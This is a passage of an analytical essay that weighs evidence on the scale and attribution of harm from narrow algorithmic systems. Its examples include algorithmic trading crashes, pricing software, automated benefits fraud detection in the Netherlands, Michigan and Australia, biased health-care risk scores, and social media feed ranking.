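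This simulation uses simple traders in a simple market, so it shows that such collusion is possible but not that it happens on any exchange. The second route is more worrying because it requires only that traders use similar software, even if that software is unsophisticated.

Data on real prices offer some support. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its prices far more often and responding to rivals much faster. Stations with no competitor nearby earned no more per litre after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

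That pattern fits software that weakens competition. It is hard to explain if the software merely predicts demand better, since a station without rivals should then have gained too. The pattern doesn't prove that the programs learned to collude, because a simple rule of matching a rival's price within minutes can also remove the rival's reason to cut it. Whether the programs learned to collude or just match prices hardly matters to drivers, but it might matter a great deal to a court. Courts applying competition law generally look for an agreement, and two programs can each learn to keep prices high without making one.

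The American case against RealPage was easier to bring because one company owned the programs. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential lease data, which it used to train its models and recommend rents to all of them. Under a proposed settlement that the department announced in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to set current rents, train its models on private data only if it was at least a year old, and accept a monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. Tenants also brought class actions, which many landlords settled.

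The RealPage case therefore supports the attribution claim, at least in its weaker versions, because investigators could name the developer, describe what its software did with the data and demand a change. The petrol stations are evidence against the claim. Researchers had to infer from statistics which stations used the software, and nobody has shown which line of code or developer decision raised prices.

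### What central banks worry about now

The Bank of England is now concerned about AI agents. These are usually built on general-purpose models, though a firm may confine one to a single job such as managing a portfolio. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that AI is deepening the connections between financial firms through shared technologies and providers. It also says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control groups of agents.

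Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Bank of England's concern that agents at different firms could receive similar information, react in similar ways and move deposits or investments faster than anyone can respond, even though each agent is doing what its owner wants. This resembles the 2010 crash, except that the agents may also behave alike because they run on the same few models. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has also raised the possibility of collusion between trading agents.

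For now, this is mostly a forecast. The committee considers the use of agents in the most important financial functions limited. In a survey that the Bank and another British regulator published in October, 80% of the firms that completed the full version used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2% had given an agent broad autonomy. To learn more before broad autonomy becomes more common, the Bank is running simulated markets with AI portfolio managers in a project called Logos. It has also contributed to 12 practices for responsible AI adoption from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, but these mostly cover how each firm manages its own systems.

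The Bank is also exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). The 2010 flash crash suggests that these switches need careful design. Stopping the whole E-mini market for five seconds may well have helped, because buyers and sellers stopped together. When firms switched off their own systems one by one, sellers were left with nobody to sell to. A kill switch could therefore cause the kind of collapse it is meant to prevent if it removes a hundred similar agents from a market while everyone else keeps trading.

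### How much damage, and whose?

According to authorities cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), the 2010 crash erased a trillion dollars. That figure was the fall in the market value of all shares, most of which nobody sold.

The actual losses were much lower, at most about $7 billion by a rough estimate. Between 2:40 and 3:00, about 2 billion shares traded for about $56 billion, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. If all of those had sold at a 10% discount, the sellers would have lost about $6 billion. The other 2%, about 40 million shares, were worth little more than $1 billion at the average price. The estimate includes the most extreme trades, which the exchanges later cancelled, and the buyers gained what the sellers lost. It leaves out futures and any lasting loss of confidence, but it is hard to see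 how those would bring the total to $100 billion. Knight's loss would have to happen more than 200 times to reach that amount.

Pricing software could do more damage in the long run, because nobody reverses an ordinary month's rent. If it added $50 a month to the rent of three million flats, tenants would pay an extra $1.8 billion a year. That harm would be widespread, but it would take more than 50 years to reach $100 billion, and most of the money would go to landlords rather than being lost.

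So markets have not produced a case that refutes the size claim, but they do refute its main support, the premise that narrow failures stay local. Losses were limited in 2010 because one exchange paused trading, other exchanges cancelled trades, and buyers came back, since nothing was really wrong with the companies. The timing also helped, because the market had another hour to recover before it closed. In October 1987, when many funds followed a simple rule of selling futures as prices fell, American shares ended a single day down more than a fifth. Economists still argue about how much the rule contributed, but the crash shows that a quick rebound is not guaranteed.

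The attribution claim holds up well for failures within one firm or one vendor's product, but poorly when harm arises from interactions between systems. Economists still disagree about what caused the 2010 crash, even though investigators knew the names of the mutual fund and the spoofer, had a record of every order, and could make people testify. Few other fields that use narrow systems keep records anywhere near as good.

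## How much harm can one decision system do? Benefits and health care

Each decision in a benefits office involves a modest sum, but one system can make tens of thousands of them about people who have little money and no lawyer. Mistakes can also take longer to correct than bad stock trades, which an exchange can cancel on the evening of a crash. A family that a tax office wrongly accuses of fraud may wait years for compensation, and may lose its savings or home in the meantime.

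The best-known cases come from the Netherlands, Michigan and Australia. The Dutch system learned from data, but the programs in Michigan and Australia followed fixed rules. Like the trading programs of 2010, those two are mainly evidence about automation. They are still relevant to AI because an agency could use a learning system in the same way.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority administers a benefit that helps parents pay for childcare. In 2013 it began using a "risk classification model" to estimate how likely each application was to be inaccurate. According to IAPP, the model used a few dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and that non-citizens got higher risk scores.

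When the model selected parents, the authority suspended their benefits and investigated them. The civil servants handling these cases could not see what information had produced a score.

Policy determined much of what happened next. If parents had forgotten a signature or paid their own share of the fees late, officials could label them fraudsters and demand large sums back at once. The authority had to show that its anti-fraud work paid for itself, so it had a reason to seize money whether or not an accusation was right. When parents asked what they had done wrong, officials often refused to tell them. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

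Amnesty International is a severe critic of the model but doesn't blame it for the whole scandal, and calls it a "small but important" part. The government's own test for who counts as a victim points the same way. In the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, the responsible minister lists five signs that officials had been biased against a parent:

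- They stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case.
- They demanded too wide a range of documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They noticed that information was missing and did not ask for it.
- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

All five describe what officials did, and a parent can meet any of them even if the model never selected the application. The number of victims therefore doesn't measure how many people the model harmed, although writers on AI often use it that way.

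The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation, records that 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025 and that the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims. The average award was about €40,400.

Even this count is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The dispute concerns parents whose benefits were stopped on the grounds that they had not answered letters. The minister called the report incorrect and incomplete, because the surviving records show only that the authority sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. She has refused to reopen the cases.

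Pinsent Masons reports that the Dutch tax authority told regulators it had stopped using nationality data in the model in October 2018, about five years after the model was introduced. The scandal became public that year, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. The Dutch data protection authority then fined the tax authority €2.75 million. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021) explains that inspectors should not have kept records of people's second nationality or used them to decide whom to investigate.

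A larger fine of €3.7 million followed in April 2022 for a blacklist, separate from the risk model, of 270,000 people whom the tax authority suspected of fraud, often wrongly (Associated Press, 2022). The blacklist included some of the parents, but it also covered other benefits and taxes. Both fines went back into the general government budget, which funds the tax authority, so their main effect was to embarrass it. After reports about yet another database, the regulator put the tax authority under increased supervision for five years, according to NL Times' *Data privacy watch dog puts Dutch Tax Authority under increased supervision* (2024). The supervision may have more effect than the fines.

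### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency came out of the 2008 recession owing the federal government $3.8 billion, and state auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, explains that the agency hired contractors to build a system to check claims and catch fraud. The system, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), launched in October 2013.

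MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with their employers' quarterly wage reports. The agency asked employers to list earnings week by week. If an employer didn't, the software divided the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks, a method the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan calls "income-spreading".

Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in January, lost her job at the end of the month, and claimed benefits in February and March. The formula would assign her $400 of earnings for every week of the quarter. She would seem to have been working while claiming benefits, and the software would flag her.

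The next step was a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the software followed logic trees, or chains of fixed rules. Certain answers, or failing to answer at all, led to a finding of fraud. The person then had 30 days to protest before the finding became final. After that, the agency could take wages and tax refunds to recover the money and penalties, which Michigan law set at 400%.

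People could miss the notices. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes how the agency sent notices to Teddy Broe, who had collected benefits in 2013, through an online account he no longer opened because his benefits had ended. The agency charged him more than $8,000 and took his tax refunds. Grant Bauserman saw his notice, for $19,910, and protested in time. The agency still took his tax refund, and accepted only three months later that he had been eligible for every payment. Both men eventually got their money back. Carr reports that others had already lost homes or gone bankrupt, and the state brought criminal charges against 186 people before dropping them in 2017.

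Most accounts repeat a 93% error rate from the state's first review, which covered 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone. Associated Press (2017) reports that the agency upheld 1,462 of those fraud findings and overturned 20,965. A fuller review later that year covered 62,784 cases against 49,910 people, so the usual estimate of about 40,000 people accused is probably too low. Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017) adds that the people in the fuller review had paid or owed a penalty and had never appealed. MIRS News Service reports separate results for cases that an investigator had also handled.

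| How the agency reached its finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | About 40,200 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

A reversal cleared someone of fraud but didn't show that they were entitled to all the money, since honest people can be overpaid. Still, a fraud test that is wrong in 85% of the cases it flags does more harm than good when an agency acts on every result.

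The automatic findings continued for 22 months. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency's director turned them off around August 2015 because her staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had earlier recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that nobody had listened, though the record doesn't show which director he told. When the US Department of Labor objected in September 2015 that an automated system may not decide whether someone committed fraud, the director replied that she could find no such rule.

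### The same arithmetic in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme used almost the same calculation as MiDAS and affected far more people, with hundreds of thousands receiving demands. From 2015 the government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income that person had reported while on benefits. If the averaged income was higher, the person had to disprove a debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

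The government abandoned the method in late 2019, when it conceded in court that averaging alone could not prove a debt. It later repaid the money and settled a class action. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against the method before the scheme began.

Robodebt is a useful comparison because it used no AI, and one person with a spreadsheet could reproduce any of its results. Michigan and Australia both did serious harm with a formula that a schoolchild could check, so the sophistication of a decision system is a poor guide to how much damage it can do.

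### Predicting cost in place of illness

In one health care case, the software did make predictions from data, and no one was accused of wrongdoing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial product that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. To find the patients with the greatest medical needs, the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, because sick people usually cost more and every insurer has records of spending.

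Race was not an input, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting care. For example, two people might have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One sees a specialist every few months, and their care costs $10,000 a year. The other can't get time off work and misses appointments, so their care costs $7,000. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the second person as less in need of help, although that person may well need it more.

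Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in a large hospital's records. At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Correcting this disparity would have given Black patients a much larger share of the extra care.

A test of how well the product did its specified job would have found little wrong, as with Bostrom and Yudkowsky's hypothetical mortgage software. The researchers could see the problem because they had both the scores and the patients' medical records, and outsiders rarely get both.

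The developer repeated the analysis on its own data, confirmed the result, and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which removed most of the bias. This lends support to the attribution claim, because investigators identified the developer, the exact design decision and a remedy. They did not find out what happened to the patients who missed the extra care, so there is no number of deaths or sum of money from the study to compare with any threshold.

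More recent disputes concern insurers that refuse to pay. In 2023 families of elderly patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long someone will need nursing care after leaving hospital. They alleged that the company used these estimates to end coverage against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth denied that the tool makes coverage decisions. In early 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the families pursue the claim that the company had broken its contracts with patients. Patients have brought similar cases against Humana over the same tool and against Cigna over a different one. Since January 2025 California has required that a doctor or other qualified professional, not an AI system alone, decide whether care is medically necessary.

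The families suing UnitedHealth emphasized how often the company reversed its denials on appeal. But few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases, so the reversal rate could be very high even if most denials were correct. Michigan's figures don't have this problem, because the state reviewed the cases of people who had never appealed. An insurer could settle much of the argument by reviewing a random sample of its denials.

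### Would clerks have done the same?

These were partly failures of government. Dutch politicians wanted harsh enforcement and got it. Michigan's legislature set the 400% penalties. Bridge Michigan reports that the state had restricted eligibility for benefits two years before MiDAS launched, and that the share of jobless residents eligible for them later fell from 40% to 27%. Steve Gray, who exposed the system's faults and was afterwards put in charge of the agency, said that the low rate "was baked into the system". Australian officials went ahead despite legal advice. A human bureaucracy with the same orders could also have ruined people, as many bureaucracies have.

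Michigan's review gives this objection some support. The state later reversed 44% of the fraud findings even in cases an investigator had looked at, which is a poor record for human investigators.

But the same review suggests that investigators prevented many false findings. If the 40,200 cases that the software decided alone had gone wrong only 44% of the time, as the cases with investigators did, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false findings. This estimate assumes that the two groups of cases were similar. They may not have been, since somebody had a reason for sending some cases to an investigator, but only a very large difference between the groups would explain the whole gap in error rates.

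Automation also meant the agency could afford to make more accusations. Over 22 months, the software alone produced more than 80 fraud findings every working day. If a proper investigation takes half a day, the agency would have needed over 40 full-time investigators to do the same work, at a time when it was trying to save money. Before automation, the cost of staff had limited how many people the agency could accuse on thin evidence, though nobody had designed it as a safeguard.

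The burden of proof also shifted to the accused. The district court found that under Michigan's older system, notices gave specific facts and a person had to exercise judgement. MiDAS treated a failure to respond as guilt. Carr reports that when lawyers began to challenge its findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. Dutch parents had to prove their entitlement without knowing what the authority doubted. In principle officials could have done this on paper, but they would have had to write tens of thousands of accusations without giving reasons, and some of them would probably have objected.

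Repairing the harm, by contrast, still depends on slow human work. Dutch case workers hear each parent's story individually. In a July 2026 letter, the ministry estimated that the committee that assessed parents' further losses would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish. The government is therefore moving those parents to quicker procedures and hopes to have compensated everyone by the end of 2027. Computer records do make it easier to find the affected cases. Michigan could list every one and review them all within two years of switching off the automatic findings, which would have been much harder with paper files in local offices.

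Amnesty International (2026) goes further and argues that nobody can design a neutral risk-profiling algorithm, because data about people always reflects past injustice. "There is no technical way to fix societal issues," says its researcher Alexander Laufer. The hospital software is a partial counterexample, since predicting a better quantity removed most of the bias. But that remedy worked because doctors had measured illness independently of the algorithm, whereas an agency learns who has committed fraud mainly by investigating people. If it has investigated foreigners more often, its records will contain more foreigners who made mistakes, and a model trained on those records will direct investigators to foreigners again. Investigating a random sample of people would help to correct this, but it would not have helped Dutch parents much while they could still lose everything they had received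 because of a missing signature.

### Measured against the thresholds

None of these systems comes near large-scale harm. The Dutch case is the most expensive for which good recent figures exist. Awards averaging €40,400 to nearly 44,000 parents come to about €1.8 billion. NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) puts the debts the government had paid or cancelled at €887 million, most owed by victims of the scandal. The total is about €2.7 billion, less than a thirtieth of $100 billion. It will rise, because the ministry expects about 26,000 claims for further losses, but even ten times the current total would be well below $100 billion.

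Compensation is a crude measure of harm. The Dutch government pays every recognised victim at least €30,000, which may be more than some of them lost, but money cannot undo an eviction or a divorce. Some victims killed themselves, and more than a thousand children from affected families went into foster care, though it is hard to know how many would have gone anyway. Michigan's refunds of $20.8 million and its later settlement of $20 million surely understate the harm there. Even if each of the 49,910 people accused had lost $100,000, though, the total would be about $5 billion, one twentieth of the threshold.

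The institutional part of the definition is harder to apply. The Dutch government fell, and many citizens lost confidence in the state. But journalists, members of parliament, regulators and judges eventually did their jobs, and the government's resignation was a form of accountability. The state has also published progress reports on its apology, which it probably would not be doing if the country's institutions had suffered damage on the scale of a million deaths.

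The harm was widespread, and severe for the people it reached, but it was limited because each agency could accuse only the people in its own records. Work on algorithmic monoculture suggests that a product shared between agencies could raise that limit. MiDAS was built on an off-the-shelf package, but Michigan had requested or accepted the rules that did the damage, so another state using the same package would not necessarily have had the same scandal.

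Investigators traced nearly all of this harm to public agencies. In the Netherlands, the responsible agency was also the developer, since the tax authority's own programmers maintained the model. In Michigan, people accused of fraud sued three outside contractors. The claims against the two that remained in the case show that it is much harder to hold a developer responsible than to identify one. FAST Enterprises configured almost all of MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions managed the project and helped write the state's requirements, which included deciding cases "without staff intervention". CSG also recommended spreading income across the quarter when better information was missing. But it had advised the agency to tell people clearly that they were suspected of fraud, and the agency ignored that advice.

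Both companies argued that the agency had caused the harm, and FAST added that it had only followed the state's instructions. The district court rejected these arguments in 2021. It pointed out that FAST's contract promised the system would comply with the law, and it quoted an earlier appeal ruling that "MiDAS did not create itself." The court did not find the companies liable, because it had to decide only whether a jury could. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported that the contractors settled in January 2024, so no jury ever decided the question.

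In 2023 the appeals court gave two agency supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that procedures like theirs were unlawful. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and the agency had not cut off benefits they were still receiving. The state fought Bauserman's lawsuit for more than eight years. In the same month as the contractors' settlement, a court approved the state's payment of $20 million to about 3,000 people.

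## Do recommendation systems harm whole societies?

A benefits agency can harm only the people in its own records, but about three billion people use Facebook every month. The systems that rank posts on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X are among the most widely used narrow systems in the world. A single known company runs each one, so if one damages whole societies, it is clear whose product is responsible. It has been much harder to prove that these systems do such damage.

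### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens the app, the platform gathers posts it could show, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model estimates how likely the person is to take actions such as liking each post, replying to it or watching its video to the end. The software multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

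X, then called Twitter, published many of its ranking weights in 2023. A like was worth 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a complaint to the moderators −369. The table applies the weights for likes and replies to two invented posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's baby photo | 20% | 1% | 0.235 |
| An insult to a politician | 4% | 4% | 0.56 |

The insult scores much higher than the photo, although the reader is five times as likely to like the photo. If there were also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reader would report the insult, its total would fall to 0.191 and the photo would come first. Small changes in the weights can therefore change what millions of people see. From 2017 Facebook gave an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like, and in 2020 it cut that weight to zero.

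Predicting what people will react to is also different from predicting what they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked several hundred Twitter users about posts from their own feeds. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38% in a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

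### What the feed experiments found

The largest experiments took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics help design trials on consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users who were given a chronological feed for three months with users who kept the usual algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

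The chronological feed led people to spend less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but about half as much uncivil content. The researchers found no significant change in *affective polarisation* (dislike of the other party and its supporters) or in how far apart people were on policy.

*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports similar results from two companion trials. People's views became no less polarised when researchers showed them less content from like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts.

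The chronological-feed trial may have underestimated the effects of Meta's normal algorithm. Meta took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, and Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the "usual" algorithm in the comparison therefore showed people less misinformation than it normally would.

Later work on X did find effects. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run without the company's cooperation. The 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a large language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved them up or down the feed for ten days in 2024. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who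 saw more felt about two points colder. A change of that size had taken roughly three years across the United States.

This is good evidence that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. It is weaker evidence about X's own algorithm, because the researchers adjusted it in a way that X does not. A ten-day trial also does not show whether the effect would grow over a year or fade as people got used to their new feeds.

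In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

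Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. It had introduced people to conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was off, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*. This may help explain the Facebook result. The 2020 trial switched off an algorithm that people had used for years, and some of its influence may have remained through the friends and pages they had added.

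*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) notes, however, that neither switch on X affected affective polarisation or which party people identified with. The X trial's result on polarisation therefore matches the Facebook trial's. A shift towards conservative opinions is not a harm in itself, and some conservatives would say that it corrected an earlier bias. People of any party might still object to one company having that much influence over opinion, particularly if nobody outside it can see how the algorithm is set.

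*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) compared people's usual feeds with five alternative rankings, four of which aimed to reduce polarisation. On average, the alternatives reduced it by only about 0.03 standard deviations, far too little to notice in any one person.

### What a trial of individuals can miss

All of these trials changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's alone, so they could miss harms that affect both groups. Suppose a town heats its homes with coal, and a researcher gives electric heaters to 100 households chosen at random. The air outside those homes will be as dirty as the air outside their neighbours', so comparing the two groups may suggest that coal smoke hardly affects anyone's lungs.

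Feeds could work in a similar way. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may learn to write angrier ones. People with chronological feeds see those posts too, and people without accounts see the same politicians on television. If an algorithm raised hostility by six points on a 100-point scale, five because politicians behaved differently and one because of the order in which each person saw posts, a perfectly run trial of individuals would find an effect of one point.

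Some testimony suggests that politicians do respond like this. According to internal Facebook documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, a Polish party's staff estimated that a 2018 change to the ranking had moved their posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. This evidence is thin, since it is one team's guess about its own behaviour and the team had an obvious reason to blame Facebook.

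A better test, which only the companies could run, would change the ranking for some whole regions and not for others. The companies sometimes change the ranking for everybody, but that leaves no comparison group. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) describes one such change, a 2021 Facebook update that reduced the visibility of political and civic news. So much else happened in American politics in those years that nobody could work out the update's effect from the national trend.

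The trials therefore don't rule out a large effect, but that is no reason to believe there is one. Comparisons between countries are evidence against the strongest versions of the accusation. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro studied 12 rich democracies over four decades. Affective polarisation grew fastest in the United States, grew more slowly in five other countries, and fell in the remaining six. People in all 12 use much the same platforms, and the American increase began long before those platforms existed. Feeds therefore can't be the main cause of polarisation everywhere, though they may have made it worse where it was already growing.

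### Facebook in Myanmar

The most serious allegation against a recommendation system concerns Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate, and about 725,000 people fled to Bangladesh within a year. Army officers and nationalist monks had spent years spreading hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook, which was the main way most internet users in the country went online.

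In its 2018 report, the UN mission called Facebook a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. The mission's chairman had gone further that March, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role". But in the report, the mission left open how far Facebook posts had led to real violence and asked for an independent investigation of that question.

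Facebook commissioned a review from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, and published it in November 2018. BSR concluded that the company had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. BSR wrote mainly about what users posted and how Facebook moderated it, and much less about how Facebook chose what to show users.

In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International concluded that Facebook's algorithmic systems had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya and that Meta had "substantially contributed" to the abuses they suffered. It relied on refugees' testimony and leaked internal documents. According to one document from 2020, more than 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, a monk notorious for anti-Muslim sermons, came from the feature that suggests what to watch next. In another, from 2016, Facebook's researchers attributed 64% of new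 memberships in extremist groups to the company's recommendations.

These documents are damning evidence of what Facebook knew, but none of them measures the effect of its ranking in Myanmar in 2017. The figure about the video dates from three years later, and the research on extremist groups concerned Germany. Many people in Myanmar also saw hateful posts because they had chosen to follow the accounts and pages that published them. Almost 12 million people were following a set of army-linked accounts and pages when Facebook removed them in August 2018. A chronological feed would also have shown followers those posts.

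Separating the two would require records of how each post reached its readers, which Meta has not published. Even with those records, researchers could not tell how many people took part in the violence because of something they had read, and soldiers acting on orders did much of the killing.

Better evidence that Facebook can contribute to violence comes from Germany. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, found that when anti-refugee posts surged, attacks on refugees increased more in towns where more people used Facebook. The difference disappeared during internet and Facebook outages. That pattern is hard to explain unless the posts caused some of the attacks. But an outage also cuts people off from pages they follow and messages from friends, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm.

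The deaths in Myanmar fall well short of a million, but driving most of a people out of its homeland could fairly count as comparable damage to a society. If somebody showed that Facebook's ranking was decisive, Myanmar would be a very strong case against the size claim. The evidence so far supports the lesser charge that Facebook became Myanmar's main source of news while it had few moderators who could read the language, and that it was slow to act on warnings.

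### Young users and the courts

In the United States, thousands of lawsuits accuse social media companies of harming children and teenagers, and the first ones reached juries in 2026. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects the companies from liability for what their users post. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers avoided that protection by challenging the design of the apps, including endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and beauty filters.

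The first plaintiff in Los Angeles was Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and later developed depression. On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that ten of the 12 jurors sided with her, one more than she needed, and put 70% of the responsibility on Meta. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

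The jurors had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, which is a lower standard than being its only cause. The companies pointed to abuse at home and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. In June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict and found "substantial evidence" of causation, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. Both companies appealed in July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026).

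Most of the other leading cases have ended without a verdict. The second Los Angeles trial, for example, ended in settlements (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026; Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026).

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Kaley against Meta and YouTube | $6 million verdict in March; under appeal |
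| New Mexico against Meta, over child safety | $375 million verdict in March, for misleading consumers about safety |
| A Kentucky school district against four companies | All four settled before the trial |
| US states against Meta | Settled in August, in the second week of the trial |
| Two teenagers against four companies | All four settled, the last of them on 2 November |

(In October a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case was about privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.)

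The states' settlement is by far the largest of these. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), Meta will pay 51 states and territories at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if its main rivals adopt similar protections. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make for users under 18. They include a two-hour daily limit and a night-time block, both of which only a parent can lift, and an end to visible like counts.

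Only one item on that list, the option of a feed without personalised ranking, deals directly with the AI. Endless scrolling and notifications don't need AI, and jurors in Los Angeles were told to disregard the content of what Kaley saw. These cases are therefore weaker evidence about narrow AI than the headlines suggest, although few people would scroll for hours without a ranking system that kept supplying things to look at.

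The plaintiffs' most striking evidence of causation came from Meta. In 2020, its researchers ran a study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that these people felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that Meta ended the project without publishing the results. Meta replied that the study was a pilot and had failed to rule out "expectation effects", in which people who believe that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better once they stop using it. Fast Company notes that some Meta staff rejected that explanation.

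A much larger trial found the same kind of improvement, but a small one. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who stayed off Facebook and 0.04 among those who stayed off Instagram. The participants were adults, so the result may not hold for children.

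Research on adolescents is mostly correlational, and the correlations are also small. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. A US National Academies committee reviewed the literature in 2023 and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level.

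*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) avoids the main weakness of individual trials because Facebook originally opened to one college at a time. It found that students' mental health got worse after Facebook reached their college, with an effect roughly a fifth as large as that of losing a job. The damage probably came from students comparing themselves with one another. Ranking is unlikely to be the cause, because Facebook launched its news feed only in September 2006, after those colleges had joined.

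Some people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is small. An average decline of 0.04 standard deviations could mean that every teenager feels very slightly worse, or that one in 50 gets worse by two standard deviations while the rest are fine. A decline of two standard deviations would move a typical teenager into the unhappiest 3%. Kaley might be one of the few who are badly affected, in which case the jury and the researchers who study averages could both be right.

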